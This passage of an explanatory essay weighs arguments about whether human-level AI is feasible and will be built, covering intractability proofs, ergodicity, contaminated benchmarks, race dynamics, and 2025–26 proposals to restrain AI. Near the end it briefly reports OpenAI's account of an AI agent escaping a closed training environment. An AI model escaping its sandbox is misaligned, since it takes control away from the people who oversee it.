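The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and nothing connects them with human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that the contradiction arises only if Dr Ingenia's method works on all such patterns. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that works on human behaviour but fails on arbitrary data. The group proved that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists already knew.

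Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. Some patterns, such as the output of cryptographic hash functions, are known to be very hard to learn, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well for other kinds of data. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same reasoning "proves" that no computer could learn to classify the photographs, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even "prove" that no computer could learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

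He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. The SAT problem is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. It is NP-hard in general but easy if no condition involves more than two variables. So showing that a puzzle belongs to a hard family doesn't show that the puzzle itself is hard.

The gap also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia has an easier job than real engineers. Perfect records help, but having to cope with arbitrary patterns may make the job much harder.

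The theorem's low standard of success is also a problem. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible system could pick human-like responses in complex situations noticeably more often than random guessing would. There are about 2 × 10^28 strings of twenty letters, and almost none would pass as an answer to a question, yet chatbots answer most questions in sensible sentences, even questions about a document as long as a book. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that rigorous tests expose many errors. Those errors are real, but a system can make many of them and still do far better than chance.

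A defender of the theorem could say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include arbitrary patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that people really do this. If the records include their written working, the patterns may also become much easier to learn. Without the working, the problem can become unnatural. For example, no other person or machine could learn to predict the messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine that failed at this would not be below human level.

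The dispute has continued with little contact between the two sides. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists his reply as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists. *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of the article, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The announcement contains no answer to Guerzhoy's objection. Because "never" extends well beyond the next few decades, the quoted statement directly denies the long-run claim for systems that learn by training.

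Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that a machine could learn human behaviour, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who claims it is inevitable must prove that a tractable procedure exists and that they have it. This is a very high standard. A supporter who says only that human-level AI is very likely in the long run doesn't need to meet it, but does need some reason to think that people will find a procedure.

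Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out brain emulation, because Dr Ingenia has only samples of behaviour to work from. Someone emulating a brain would also have a map of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, so they wouldn't have to guess the program from its outputs.

### Two kinds of average

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they involve. A surprisingly large number concern limits on learning. According to these arguments, an ability may be computable, and a large enough network could have it, but no feasible amount of training data would produce it.

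Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument about AI in general, though they reach the stronger conclusion that AGI is mathematically impossible. They first defended this in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As strict materialists, they don't think minds contain anything nonphysical. They accept the theorem that neural networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function, but reply that it doesn't show how to find the right network, or that human behaviour follows a fixed function.

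In their view, computers can only run mathematical models, and human intelligence is the product of a complex system. By this they mean a system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that people can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so faster computers would still lack an adequate model of human intelligence.

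The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because the average of one person's million rolls and the average of one roll each by a million people will both almost certainly be very close to 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who wins half the rounds has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Suppose many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should end up at about $13,000 because a few of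 them win enormous amounts, but the typical player will have about 52 cents, and only about one in seven will be ahead.

A similar gap between averages would matter for machine learning. A system that does well on its training examples will probably do well on new ones if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to turn up as before. If the process that produces the examples isn't ergodic, that distribution may change, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world people live in are never ergodic, and that nobody can therefore ever collect an adequate sample.

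The betting example shows a weakness in this argument. The gamble is not ergodic, but two numbers and a coin toss describe it completely, and anyone can calculate both averages in advance. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that real complex systems lack the recurring patterns of such a simple case. Their argument then depends on that lack of patterns, but the world has plenty of patterns. Objects fall, infections spread between people who meet, and a customer who has waited an hour is usually annoyed.

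Some patterns hold even in places that are new to everyone. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives the example of the Moon. Evolution did not prepare human brains for the Moon, but they work there because it is enough like Earth for past experience to remain a useful guide. In a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past, human brains would fail too.

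### Whether anyone could obtain a model of a mind

Landgrebe and Smith have three replies to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain, which rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle:

- The principle is a conjecture, and physics offers only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or highly idealised settings.
- A simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. A brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so nobody could obtain either.
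- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one of the many courses that its life could take. It wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

The point about the missing equations and starting state matters most for feasibility, because it would mean that nobody could set up a simulation even if one is possible. It would be decisive if an emulation had to track every particle, but current plans aim for much less detail. Landgrebe and Smith think that the whole system has to work, because even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs how people think. But intoxication affects a large part of the brain at once, so it doesn't show that every detail matters.

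The third reply contains a large concession, because a person's life is also just one course among many, and no human brain can reliably predict an open environment. A perfect simulation of a competent nurse would be a competent nurse, even if it couldn't predict what would happen next week.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes a similar objection to the book. He argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when people act on very imperfect ones. They warn, for example, that a machine with an inadequate model of language might answer a cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, but people under pressure do both. Landgrebe and Smith also think that self-driving cars would need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have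 it. Rapaport suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers do, even if they have some that a human would avoid.

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to unpredictable events without preparation. They accept that the brain has this ability and, as materialists, that it comes from physical processes. So unpredictability alone can't prevent a machine from having it, and they need some further difference between brains and everything people could build. They argue that nobody can write down or learn a model of the brain. But evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and AI companies train networks that do things nobody could have specified in advance.

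Matching people's abilities is also different from predicting what a particular person will do. Rapaport reports a colleague's observation that human-level intelligence covers a range, and an AI system only has to fall somewhere within it. Small errors in a weather model grow until its forecast for a particular day two months ahead is worthless, but the simulated weather still has realistic rain and storms. Similarly, a simulated person could soon start saying different things from the original and still hold a sensible conversation.

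Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot" in the book. It may mean that people currently know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, but most of their evidence concerns methods already tried. They argue that a new method would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport replies that the distant ancestors of Newton and Leibniz couldn't have imagined calculus either. He adds that one of Landgrebe and Smith's own authorities on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

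He compares Landgrebe and Smith's whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. They may be right about the limits of statistical learning, but they would also have to rule out other ways of building AI.

### What contaminated tests show

Supporters of AI often answer arguments like these with test scores. Landgrebe and Smith respond that many of the scores are unreliable, partly because of contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a system's training data. The system can then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out.

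Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from public GitHub projects. On a smaller set that people had checked, the best systems were scoring near 80 per cent. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on that smaller set. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

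Remembering the solution inflates a model's score, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting programs that worked. The audit therefore shows that the scores are unreliable, but not that they are all inflated.

A later version of the test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored over 70 per cent on the older version. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

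Landgrebe and Smith describe problems with other tests too. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting such contamination works reliably in every setting. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

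They acknowledge that a broken test can't show whether a machine has an ability, let alone prove that no machine could ever have it. They also note that models continue to improve on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly.

However, Landgrebe and Smith go on to predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good check on this, since nobody has written a solution that could have contaminated the training data. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been open since 1859, and the AI-assisted proof came a month after their paper.

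Human mathematicians learn from papers and from one another, so a sceptic who objects that the proofs combine techniques from existing papers, or that mathematicians guided some of the work, would have to object to human proofs too. If combining familiar techniques can settle a question that nobody had answered in over 160 years, a solution's absence from the training data is not the barrier that Landgrebe and Smith describe.

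The mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's central claim. Mathematics has strict rules that don't change while somebody is working on a problem, so it is much closer to what they call a "logic system" than a conversation or a hospital ward is. METR's finding that models do much worse on tasks that call for judgement fits their view better, but it could also have arisen because companies have trained models mostly on problems with answers a computer can check. Their prediction would be more persuasive if models kept failing in changing, open-ended situations after years of serious effort to train them for those.

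Another premise of Landgrebe and Smith's book, in Rapaport's reconstruction, is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Machines now prove important theorems, one of the most demanding things people do, without emulating a brain. This makes the premise hard to defend, though it doesn't show that machines could learn everything else in the same way.

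### What a sound proof would need

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith's book gives this as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable proof about AGI. Turing's result still allows programs to determine whether many particular programs will stop, and nobody has shown that people can solve the general problem.

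A proof that human-level AI isn't feasible would have to start with an exact definition of human-like behaviour that people themselves satisfy. Guerzhoy regards the lack of such a definition as a basic barrier, because nobody can prove a theorem about data they can't describe mathematically. The proof would also have to use some feature of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. If it used only the fact that behaviour consists of inputs and outputs, it would also imply that models can't learn to classify ImageNet images, which they already do.

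A proof that human-level AI cannot be built would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. On average over all conceivable problems, no learning method beats any other, but a method with the right bias can do very well on a particular kind of problem. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to images. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable bias for human behaviour as a whole, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible.

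*10 quick takes about AGI* notes that results about computational complexity mainly describe what happens to fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. People deal with situations of limited length and often settle for a rough answer. A proof would have to show that even finding rough answers to problems of that length takes more computation than is feasible. It would also have to cover every source of information that engineers could use, including brain maps as well as records of behaviour.

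If such a proof were correct, the existence of people would be the hardest thing to explain. Children learn to behave like humans in under twenty years, from limited experience. A defender of the proof can reply that evolution gave them the right inductive bias, but must then explain how a blind physical process found it. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the assumption. A simpler possibility is that producing such creatures was not one of the hard cases.

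Even if the brain evolved through extraordinary luck, that would not stop engineers from copying it, so a proof that human-level AI cannot be built would also need to show that nobody could ever copy a brain well enough. Guerzhoy also thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

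## Whether people would build it

Even if human-level AI is feasible, people might decide against building it or lose the chance, so the argument also depends on its third premise, that someone will eventually build it.

### Money and rivals

Roughly half of the world's income, more than $50 trillion a year, comes from work. Companies could take a share of that by selling AI tools that help workers, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that such tools will lose out to machines that replace the worker altogether. For example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, however good the equipment is, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in this argument being right.

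Companies have little reason to build AI that matches people at tasks nobody will pay for. Commercial incentives are therefore a better reason to expect human-level AI if the definition is based on paid work than if it covers everything people can do.

Competition strengthens the case, because only one competitor needs to build human-level AI. If 50 companies and governments each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back for good, and decided independently, the chance that all of them held back would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. But their decisions may not be independent. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries with very different cultures have become similarly cautious about some technologies without a formal agreement. Hardly any country pursues genetic modification of people, for example, and China imprisoned a scientist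 who edited the genes of babies. If all 50 decisions depended on the same reason for holding back, the chance that all of them held back could be close to 90 per cent.

People often describe AI development as an arms race, in which each side has to build because the other will. Grace tests this with some simple games. In one, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit, so holding back is better if the other player does too. If the other player builds, a player loses ten units on average by holding back and six by building, so building is better.

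With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and otherwise copy the other player. If the disaster means losing a hundred units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent and the upper one does not change. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, which is close to that lower threshold.

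The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, so the exact thresholds mean little. But rivalry need not force anyone to build if both sides take the danger seriously and trust each other to hold back. This restraint may not last, because if safety research cut the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, both players should build.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a general principle that would cover human-level AI, and calls it the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

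He uses "possible" to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture would therefore be false if some important capability were physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried, or if people could have developed it but never did, although research continued. The conjecture thus combines the second and third premises of the argument for human-level AI and extends them to all important technology. Someone who doubts either premise has the same reason to doubt the conjecture.

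Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the sand is research effort and the box is the space of possible capabilities. Where people pour affects which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. He argues that, similarly, better instruments and understanding eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

The image of sand filling a box leaves out deliberate restraint. A ban on AI alone would have to hold while the rest of science advanced, and because that science continued, the ban wouldn't meet Bostrom's condition for an exception. If the ban lasted forever, the conjecture would be wrong. Bostrom also gives a milder version, in which people obtain *most* of the important capabilities, and human-level AI could be one of the few they don't.

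Bostrom notes that people can obtain a capability without using it. He treats a technology as information, so the knowledge of how to make a tractor is the technology and the tractor is its product. People who had emulated a chimpanzee's brain might know how to emulate a human brain and decide not to. The conjecture would then have come true for human-level AI, but the long-run claim would still be false.

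### A future already written

Under Bostrom's conjecture, people can choose which technologies come first, but Barnett and colleagues defend a form of technological determinism that leaves much less room for choice. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor.

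Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process still used to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found currency, irrigation, tax officials and a professional army. AI seems to fit the pattern, since they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

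A list of inventions can show that several people often reach an invention at about the same time, but it can't show how many feasible technologies nobody ever built. Some valuable inventions also came surprisingly late. Grace notes that people had noticed many times over thousands of years that moulds and plants can stop bacteria from growing. Alexander Fleming saw this again in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn his mould into a drug until 1939.

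The history of penicillin counts against the view that valuable technologies appear almost as soon as they can, but it fits the long-run claim because somebody did eventually develop the drug. A supporter of that claim only needs to believe that people are unlikely to leave human-level AI unbuilt for ever, not that its development is inevitable.

### Disaster, disinclination and prevention

Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that stop people from building AI even though they are able to. Some are motivational, as when people decide that they don't want AI enough to build it. Others are situational, as when a nuclear war destroys the necessary industry or a government stops researchers who want to continue.

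Chalmers's prediction that AI will come "absent defeaters" isn't trivial, since it would still be wrong if AI proved too hard to build. The long-run claim has no such qualification, so its supporters have to estimate how likely defeaters are. Knowledge of AI won't help them much with this. Chalmers thinks nothing in the study of AI itself can rule out defeaters such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

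The long-run claim would be false only if something permanently prevented human-level AI. If a war set technology back by five hundred years, Chalmers's "within centuries" might need its qualification, but human-level AI could still come afterwards. Permanent obstacles would include human extinction, a ban that never ended, or a cycle in which civilisation kept collapsing before anyone could build human-level AI. Recurrent collapse is one of Bostrom's four families of scenarios for humanity's future, along with extinction, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition.

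### Which comes first

Suppose that human-level AI is feasible and has a constant hazard rate of 2 per cent, and that the yearly chance of a permanent defeater is 0.2 per cent. The chance that one or the other happens in a given year is then about 2.2 per cent, and arrival accounts for 2 of those 2.2 points. Every year is alike, so the proportion is the same however long the wait lasts. If a is the yearly chance of arrival and d is the yearly chance of a permanent defeater, the chance that arrival comes first is

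a / (a + d) = 0.02 / 0.022 ≈ 91 per cent.

If d is 1 per cent, the chance falls to 67 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent over a century, which is very pessimistic for an event people never recover from. A yearly risk of 0.2 per cent adds up to 18 per cent over the same period.

Suppose that governments halt AI research for 50 years and then let it resume at the old pace. If the chance of a permanent defeater is 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the halt without one is 0.998 to the power of 50, or about 90 per cent. Multiplying this by the 91 per cent chance of reaching human-level AI without a halt gives about 82 per cent. The 50-year delay therefore lowers the chance that human-level AI ever arrives by only about nine percentage points.

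A ban with no fixed end can reduce the chance of eventual arrival further. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would last about a century on average if nothing else intervened. The chance that it ends before a permanent defeater occurs is 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of eventual arrival.

| Yearly chance of a permanent defeater | No halt | 50-year halt | Ban with a 1% yearly chance of ending | Ban with a 0.1% yearly chance of ending |
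|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 91% | 82% | 76% | 30% |
| 1% | 67% | 40% | 33% | 6% |

At the lower level of risk, only the ban in the last column makes it unlikely that AI will eventually reach human level. That ban would last about a thousand years on average, and few human institutions have survived that long.

The table assumes that the risk of disaster is independent of AI, but AI below human level might itself cause a disaster, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Suppose that AI research is responsible for four fifths of a 1 per cent yearly risk, and that people use a 50-year halt to learn how to do the research safely. The yearly risk then falls to 0.2 per cent during the halt and stays there afterwards, and the chance that human-level AI eventually arrives rises from 67 per cent to 82 per cent. Someone who wants human-level AI to exist one day could therefore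 have a good reason to support a halt now.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided because of concerns about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other examples are nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate.

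People sometimes don't pursue a technology even when it could be worth enormous sums. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that it would cost only $1–10 billion a year. Yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the necessary experiments. Heninger also studied trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them. Regulators have a strong incentive to refuse because they are blamed if something they approve goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well.

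AI Impacts' biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone able to act could have captured the value. Cooling the planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them for it. AI companies already charge for what they build, so they probably have a stronger incentive to build it.

Most of the technologies on Grace's list have been built. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, but France went on building them. These examples support Grace's point that people can slow a technology down. They don't show that a feasible technology can go unbuilt forever, because that would require restraint everywhere. Human cloning and large-scale geoengineering are closer to being examples of that.

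Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job for a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. That is reasonable, but it makes determinism hard to test, because very few modern cases of restraint are more than a century old and the same argument would excuse almost all of them.

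Geoengineering shows how quickly a taboo can weaken. Scientists proposed it in 1974 but mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. By 2008 the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold, though nobody has yet used geoengineering on a large scale.

Nuclear power is better evidence for lasting restraint. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by the same fraction. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Neglecting a technology can therefore keep it expensive, although Bostrom expects a neglected technology to become easier to develop as the rest of science advances.

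AI will probably follow Bostrom's pattern more closely, because so much of what it needs has other uses. People would keep improving chips for phones, games and weather forecasts even if advanced AI were banned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, argues that restraint by every powerful actor would only postpone the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. A ban would also be hard to police. AI Impacts points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

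Grace doesn't expect to prevent AGI for ever either, and writes that delay is "probably finite by default". But Grace also criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as worthless. A fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to most people alive today, even though it hardly affects the claim that AI will eventually reach human level.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Hanna and Bender argue that talk of inevitable AGI helps technology executives raise billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. They link promises of AGI to the Stargate data-centre project, which its backers announced beside President Trump in January 2025, and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed that year. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

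Others object that the argument discourages people from making choices. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at UMass Boston describes hearing it in one field after another, always with the advice to learn to use AI or be left out of the future. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied directly to the Mechanize essay, which ends with a job advertisement for engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable". His *Technocalvinism* rejects total determinism and argues that people can at least steer which technologies come first.

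People can profit from a true claim, so none of this shows that human-level AI won't arrive. But it is a good reason to give little weight to executives' confidence and look at their arguments instead. "Inevitable" is also the wrong word for an event with a 67 or even a 91 per cent chance.

Executives who call AGI inevitable may also be helping to bring it about. Voters and governments are less likely to attempt a ban if they believe that every ban must fail.

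Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more basic objection that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. In Bender's view, people have used the idea to organise how they understand the world and where they put resources. A supporter can avoid part of this objection by dropping the term and predicting that machines will do particular things that people do, but would then have to list those things, which raises the problem of definition again.

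### Attempts at restraint in 2025 and 2026

None of the main proposals of these two years would rule out human-level AI for good. The proposal aimed most directly at it is a lawsuit that four American non-profits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. In their complaint, the non-profits object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". According to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and lists developing AGI or superintelligence among the practices it calls unlawful.

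No court had ruled on the case when these reports appeared. A complete victory would probably delay human-level AI, since these companies include several of the leading developers. It wouldn't bind their competitors in China or elsewhere, and American lawmakers could later change the rules.

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has since collected more than 71,000 signatures. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports developing it. In the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with this position and 5 per cent supported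 the status quo, according to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". As written, the ban would only limit AI beyond human level. In practice, it might also delay human-level AI on a strict definition, because a system with uneven abilities might already count as superintelligent by the time it matched the best people at its weakest tasks. The ban has conditions for ending, so it is meant to delay superintelligence, not necessarily to prevent it.

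OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI didn't say where the first threshold should be or who would enforce it. Limits on superintelligence would delay human-level AI only if the first threshold were set very low.

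OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop for a while. It says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and gives this as its reason for wanting rules that all developers share.

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that this would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. A system could meet all these requirements and still match people at everything, so the compact would regulate human-level AI without preventing it. It could delay human-level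 AI if governments strictly enforced the principle of human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Developers required to supply such proof before going further might have to wait a long time.

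## Definitions based on performance, and which have been met

Performance definitions, the usual way to make "human-level" precise, consider only what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. AI met the oldest of these, the Turing test, in 2025. By late 2026 it had not clearly met the more demanding ones, and some of them had no adequate tests.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if the interrogator "cannot reliably identify the human" (Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*).

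Jones and Bergen ran the game in 2025 with 284 people, some of them students and the rest paid online participants. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, the length Turing had suggested. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included as a check on the interrogators, 23 per cent of the time, in some cases because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and a newer model, GPT-5, which was picked as the human 59 per cent of the time.

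Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can be more convincing than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

To do this, the models needed instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When GPT-4.5 was instructed only to convince the interrogator that it was human, and was given some background information, it won 36 per cent of its games. GPT-4o, also with only the basic instructions, won 21 per cent, which was no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system.

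The test is a poor measure of ability. Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and they probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. A machine that could answer every question but admitted to being a machine would lose every game. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

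AI has passed the standard Turing test, but harder versions are possible. The interrogators could be experts, practise beforehand, win money for correct answers, or talk to the witnesses for hours. A much better test of general ability would be the "Turing-AGI Test" described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, in which the judge can set any task and neither the machine nor the human knows it in advance.

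### Most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". The comparison is with people who do the work for a living, so a system has to be better at accounting than accountants, not just the average person, who has never done any.

The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". It could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. The choice matters because some valuable work is physical, and a system confined to computers could meet the definition only if physical work makes up less than half of the total by the chosen measure.

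The set of valuable work also changes. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now outperform people at most of that work. Food became cheap, workers moved to other jobs, and most economic value now comes from work those machines can't do. If AI has the same effect on office work, it could keep falling short of the definition even as it improves. A fixed list of the jobs that existed in 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, would prevent this, but the charter has no such list.

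Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and asks why economic value should be the threshold for general intelligence at all. This is a good reason to doubt that the charter defines intelligence, but it matters less to someone who wants to know when machines could replace most workers.

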